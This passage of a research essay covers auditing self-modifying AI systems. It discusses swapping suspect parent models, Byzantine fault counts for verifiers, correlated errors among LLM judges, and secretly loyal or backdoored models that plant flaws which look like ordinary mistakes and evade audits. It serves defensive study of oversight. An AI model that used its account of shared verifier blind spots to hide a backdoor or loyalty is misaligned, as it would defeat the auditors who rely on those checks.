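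His sixth requirement is that a system may change itself only in ways that keep its later training runs reproducible and auditable. He calls this an open research problem and connects it to work on agents that must trust their successors. If someone solved it, people could check every generation of a self-modifying system against its declared inputs. The system could still choose worse inputs each time, and reviewers would have to notice that themselves.

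## How many verifiers are needed, and how different must they be?

If auditors suspect a parent model, they could replace it with an unrelated one, much as diverse double-compiling (DDC) does with compilers. In a learning system, this approach is exact where the specification determines the output and approximate elsewhere.

### Swapping the parent

A *tokeniser* is the program that splits text into numbered tokens before a model reads it. Its vocabulary and rules allow only one correct output for each text, so two independently written tokenisers should agree exactly. An auditor can run a second tokeniser over the whole training set and compare hashes of the two outputs. The two programs might differ on text outside the set, but that wouldn't affect this training run.

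The same comparison works for code that shuffles data from a declared seed, and for test harnesses that score recorded answers against a fixed key. It also works for numerical kernels, the small programs that do a GPU's arithmetic, if the order of every addition is specified, as Gensyn did for RepOps. When a self-modifying system rewrites any of this code, comparing it with a separately written version will reveal any change that affected the run, unless both versions contain that change.

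Data that a model writes is harder to check. Suppose that model *P* wrote the training data for its successor, *M*. An auditor who suspects *P* asks an honest model, *H*, to write a replacement set, and trains *M′* on it:

*M* = train(data(*P*)) and *M′* = train(data(*H*)).

*H* uses different words and examples, so *M* and *M′* have different weights even if *P* is clean. In DDC, a second round removes the differences introduced by the second compiler. A second round probably wouldn't do the same here, because no specification determines which million examples a good model should write, and *M′* would pass on some of *H*'s tendencies. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a parent only filters or grades data, since two uncompromised filters will rarely reject exactly the same pages.

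The auditor therefore has to compare behaviour and allow for harmless differences, and that allowance can hide a lot of tampering. Suppose *M* and *M′* disagree on 5% of ordinary prompts for harmless reasons, and a backdoor makes them disagree on one more prompt in every 100,000. Even if the auditor knew the harmless rate exactly, the extra disagreement would reach twice the sampling error only after about two billion prompts. A slight bias on one subject is also easy to hide, because uncompromised models have biases too.

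The best available test would measure the honest variation instead of guessing it:

1. Check every part that has a fixed correct output exactly, so that any systematic difference comes from the parent.
2. Train several successors on data from the suspect parent and several on data from honest substitutes of different ancestry, changing the seed each time.
3. Once training has finished, have people who took no part in it write questions about the behaviour that would do the most harm.
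4. Look for behaviours on which every successor of the suspect parent scores higher than every successor of the substitutes.

With five successors in each group, chance would produce a complete separation one time in 252. An auditor who examined 1,000 behaviours should expect about four separations by chance, and more because honest parents differ in style. A separation is therefore only a reason to train new successors and repeat the test, perhaps with the weight comparisons that Egan and colleagues developed. Finding no separation would not rule out a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the questions. The test's error rates are unknown, and ten training runs would be affordable only for small models.

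### Counting corrupted verifiers

A substitute may be corrupted too, so an auditor will want more than one verifier. Let *f* be the largest number of verifiers that could be corrupted.

| Number | What it guarantees | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| *f* + 1 verifiers | At least one is honest | Somebody can test an objection on its merits |
| 2*f* + 1 verifiers | Most are honest | Honest verifiers judge the same system and judge it correctly |
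| 3*f* + 1 participants | The honest ones can agree on what the sender told them | Messages arrive, and each receiver knows who sent them |

The scheme by Srivastava and colleagues works with the smallest number of verifiers because a judge can repeat the disputed training step. Repeating a step can't settle an objection that a model "seems manipulative", so that decision may come down to a vote, which needs an honest majority.

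The largest number comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes generals trying to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors. Suppose a developer tells two auditors the hash of a model. The first auditor receives hash A, but the second claims to have received hash B. The first auditor can't tell whether the developer sent two different hashes or the second auditor is lying, because the evidence is the same in both cases. Lamport and colleagues show that no procedure for three participants can reliably solve this problem.

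Adding a third auditor solves this problem, as long as only one of the four participants is dishonest. Each auditor reports the hash they received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three reports. If one auditor lies, the other two each still have two true reports. If the developer lies, all three auditors are honest, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same result.

Signatures make the extra participants unnecessary. If the developer has to sign every hash, the second auditor can't invent one, and two different signed hashes prove that the developer cheated. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed messages allow honest participants to agree despite any number of traitors. Auditors should insist on signatures, because otherwise a developer could show a clean model to the strictest auditor and a different one to everyone else.

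All three numbers depend on *f*, which the theory doesn't specify. If a single cause could corrupt every verifier, *f* equals the number of verifiers, so adding more never satisfies any of the conditions.

### Why redundancy answers only independent faults

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a dependable machine from undependable parts. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same value. Small circuits called restoring organs then bring a mostly correct bundle closer to full agreement. According to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023), a circuit of *N* gates grows to a size proportional to *N* log *N*, and its output is very likely correct if gates malfunction rarely and independently.

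To see how a restoring organ works, suppose a fraction *x* of the wires in a bundle are wrong, and each new wire takes the majority value of three old ones picked at random. The new wire is wrong with probability

3*x*² − 2*x*³,

so an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%. The majority gates also make errors of their own, with probability *ε*. When a bundle is almost evenly split, each stage multiplies its small margin in favour of the right value by about 1.5 × (1 − 2*ε*). The margin grows only if *ε* is below 1/6, which is the limit that *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009) gives for von Neumann's result.

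If all the gates have the same design fault, the wires in a bundle go wrong together. The correct wires are then in the minority, and the restoring organ changes them to match the wrong ones.

Verifiers that share a blind spot have the same problem. Suppose each verifier misses a certain corruption with probability 0.2, and a quarter of these misses have a cause that affects all the verifiers at once. The chance that all *k* of them miss it is then about

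0.05 + 0.15ᵏ.

| Verifiers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if a quarter are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

Going from three verifiers to ten lowers the risk by only a third of a percentage point. Keeping three but halving the shared part of their misses would lower it to 3.0%. Extra verifiers also cause more false alarms if any one of them can block a release. If each independently flagged 1% of clean systems, ten would block nearly 10% of them.

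### Programs that fail together

The quarter in this example is invented, but experiments show that shared errors are common. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests.

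But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed together. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and all the common faults they had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds.

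Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it is pointless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) and got a similar result. They made 69 attempts with five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

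Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 tests, presumably the same ones. Voting therefore removed the unusual errors but not the shared ones, as the common-cause formula predicts.

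*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of variety make majority voting more reliable, using twelve models' solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share was only 24% when all five solutions came from one model. Varying the prompts made almost no difference, since the share was 44% with varied prompts and 42% with one type of prompt. This suggests that SICA gained little from the variety among its three reviewers, which apparently differed only in their prompts.

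No combination was more reliable than the best single model. Most of the twelve models were small or already dated, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

### Judges that err together

Verifiers of AI systems often have to judge answers rather than write programs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

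Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrates more accurate models, because it can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. A model judging its successor would therefore tend to approve the errors the successor inherited and might reject some of the successor's improvements.

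Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between developers. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was better by ten percentage points on the multiple-choice version of the test.

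Newer studies express the overlap as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they carry about as much independent information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*, so adding judges of the same kind soon stops helping. The results below come from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

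| Study | Panel | Average correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier models and five open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models from different companies were correct about 92% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation was about the same among frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between frontier and small open models was only 0.07, so adding five weaker judges to six frontier ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges.

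The mixed panel was more independent but less accurate. It was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of the three frontier models. Weaker judges are more useful for raising objections that somebody else checks than for casting equal votes.

In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges. But Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, on questions that people often disagree about, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. That definition also favours people over models in a comparison, because the majority of those 100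 people is always counted as right.

The average correlation can also mislead when errors are concentrated in a few judges. Hossain and colleagues found that the measured correlation can then fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. A panel with several corrupted judges might therefore look more independent than a clean one.

### Where the dependence comes from

Most large models are trained on much of the same web text, so one misleading or poisoned page can reach several of them. Distillation links models more closely, because a student model may copy its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. Draganov and colleagues showed that hidden preferences can also pass between model families through ordinary text.

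These links aren't always public. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. Someone choosing verifiers by company would have counted these two as separate, although they were practically the same verifier.

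Two verifiers that use the same arithmetic library, test harness or judging prompt will also share its faults. Models from one developer may share data filters, a written specification and employees with access to all the models. Changing only the random seed adds very little independence. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen judge with different seeds, and the second copy added 0.11 of an effective judge.

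It is less clear why frontier models from different companies make such similar errors. When Hossain and colleagues controlled for question difficulty, the correlation hardly changed on one of their two datasets. They also trained three small models with a common type of reinforcement learning, which slightly reduced the correlation. If the cause is unknown, developers can't be confident of removing it.

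### Could rival companies check one another?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. The actor might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that made the model. Checks by other companies' models look most promising for this kind of corruption, because somebody has to put the loyalty there and one actor is unlikely to have reached every company. If Claude has a secret loyalty, Gemini and GPT probably don't have the same one, so they could review its work and point out anything suspicious.

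The argument resembles Wheeler's reply to Knight and Leveson, that two compilers are unlikely to acquire the same backdoor by accident. It is much weaker when training corrupts models without an attacker. For example, if current training methods tend to make models deceptive, every company's model might become deceptive for the same reason.

Even for planted loyalties, a reviewer without the loyalty still has to notice its effects. A loyal model could add a security flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that small demonstrations of secret loyalty already evade audits that see only a model's inputs and outputs. If two reviewers each have an independent 2% chance of sharing the loyalty, both would share it 0.04% of the time. But if each has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, and a quarter of the misses are shared,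 two reviewers without the loyalty would both miss it 7.3% of the time, so in this example missing the same flaw is a far bigger problem than sharing the loyalty.

The argument also depends on the companies being more separate than they are. A state could have agents in several of them, or an attacker could poison a public dataset that they all use. If one company moved far ahead, its rivals' models might not understand the work they were meant to review. A company would also have to show its unreleased work to a competitor's model, and the competitor could gain from a false alarm. A government or an independent auditor could reduce these commercial risks by running the rival models instead.

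Cross-company review still helps against planted corruption, because an attacker would have to do much more to defeat it. But agreement between companies' models is poor evidence against a fault their training methods may share.

### Specifying an adequate reference

Tests alone can't establish that verifiers are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. Even at lower standards of reliability, tests provide limited evidence. If two verifiers examined all 56 AuditBench models and never both missed the same one, the 95% upper limit on their joint miss rate would still be about 5%. The true limit would be higher, because the 56 models have only 14 hidden behaviours between them.

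The case for a reference therefore has to rest largely on its history. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers don't rely on chance to make redundant parts different. They look for causes that could make the parts fail together and change the design to remove them. The same approach suggests these requirements for a model that serves as a reference:

| Aspect | Requirement |
|---|---|
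| Ancestry | It shares no base model with the system under test, and neither has learned from the other's outputs |
| Data | No model from the suspect line wrote, filtered or graded its training data, and a tamper-proof record shows this |
| Tools | It uses separate software and prompts, or an exact check covers whatever it shares |
| Hardware | It runs on a different type of processor, on machines that the system can't reach |
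| Operator | The people who run it don't answer to the system's developer, and they hold their own keys |
| Choice | The auditor chooses it, after the developer has signed the hash of the finished system |

Hardly any language model will meet all of these requirements, but not every check needs them all. A second copy of the same model on another machine is an adequate reference for a random memory fault. For a backdoor planted at one company, a rival's model may be adequate if its training ended before the attack. But if all language models might learn the suspected fault, the reference has to be something other than a language model, such as a proof checker, a test that people wrote or a human expert.

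Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) supports several of these requirements. It recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, audit the finished model and prevent anyone from swapping the deployed model. It also suggests experiments in which the defender moves last and the attacker can't practise against the defender's methods. Forethought presents this as a rough research note, but having the defender move last agrees with Wheeler's experience with compilers, where the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack.

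An auditor could keep a pool of five suitable references and draw one at random after the developer has signed the hash. An attacker who had corrupted one of the five would have a one-in-five chance of the auditor drawing it. If the auditor announced the choice before training began, the attacker would know which one to corrupt.
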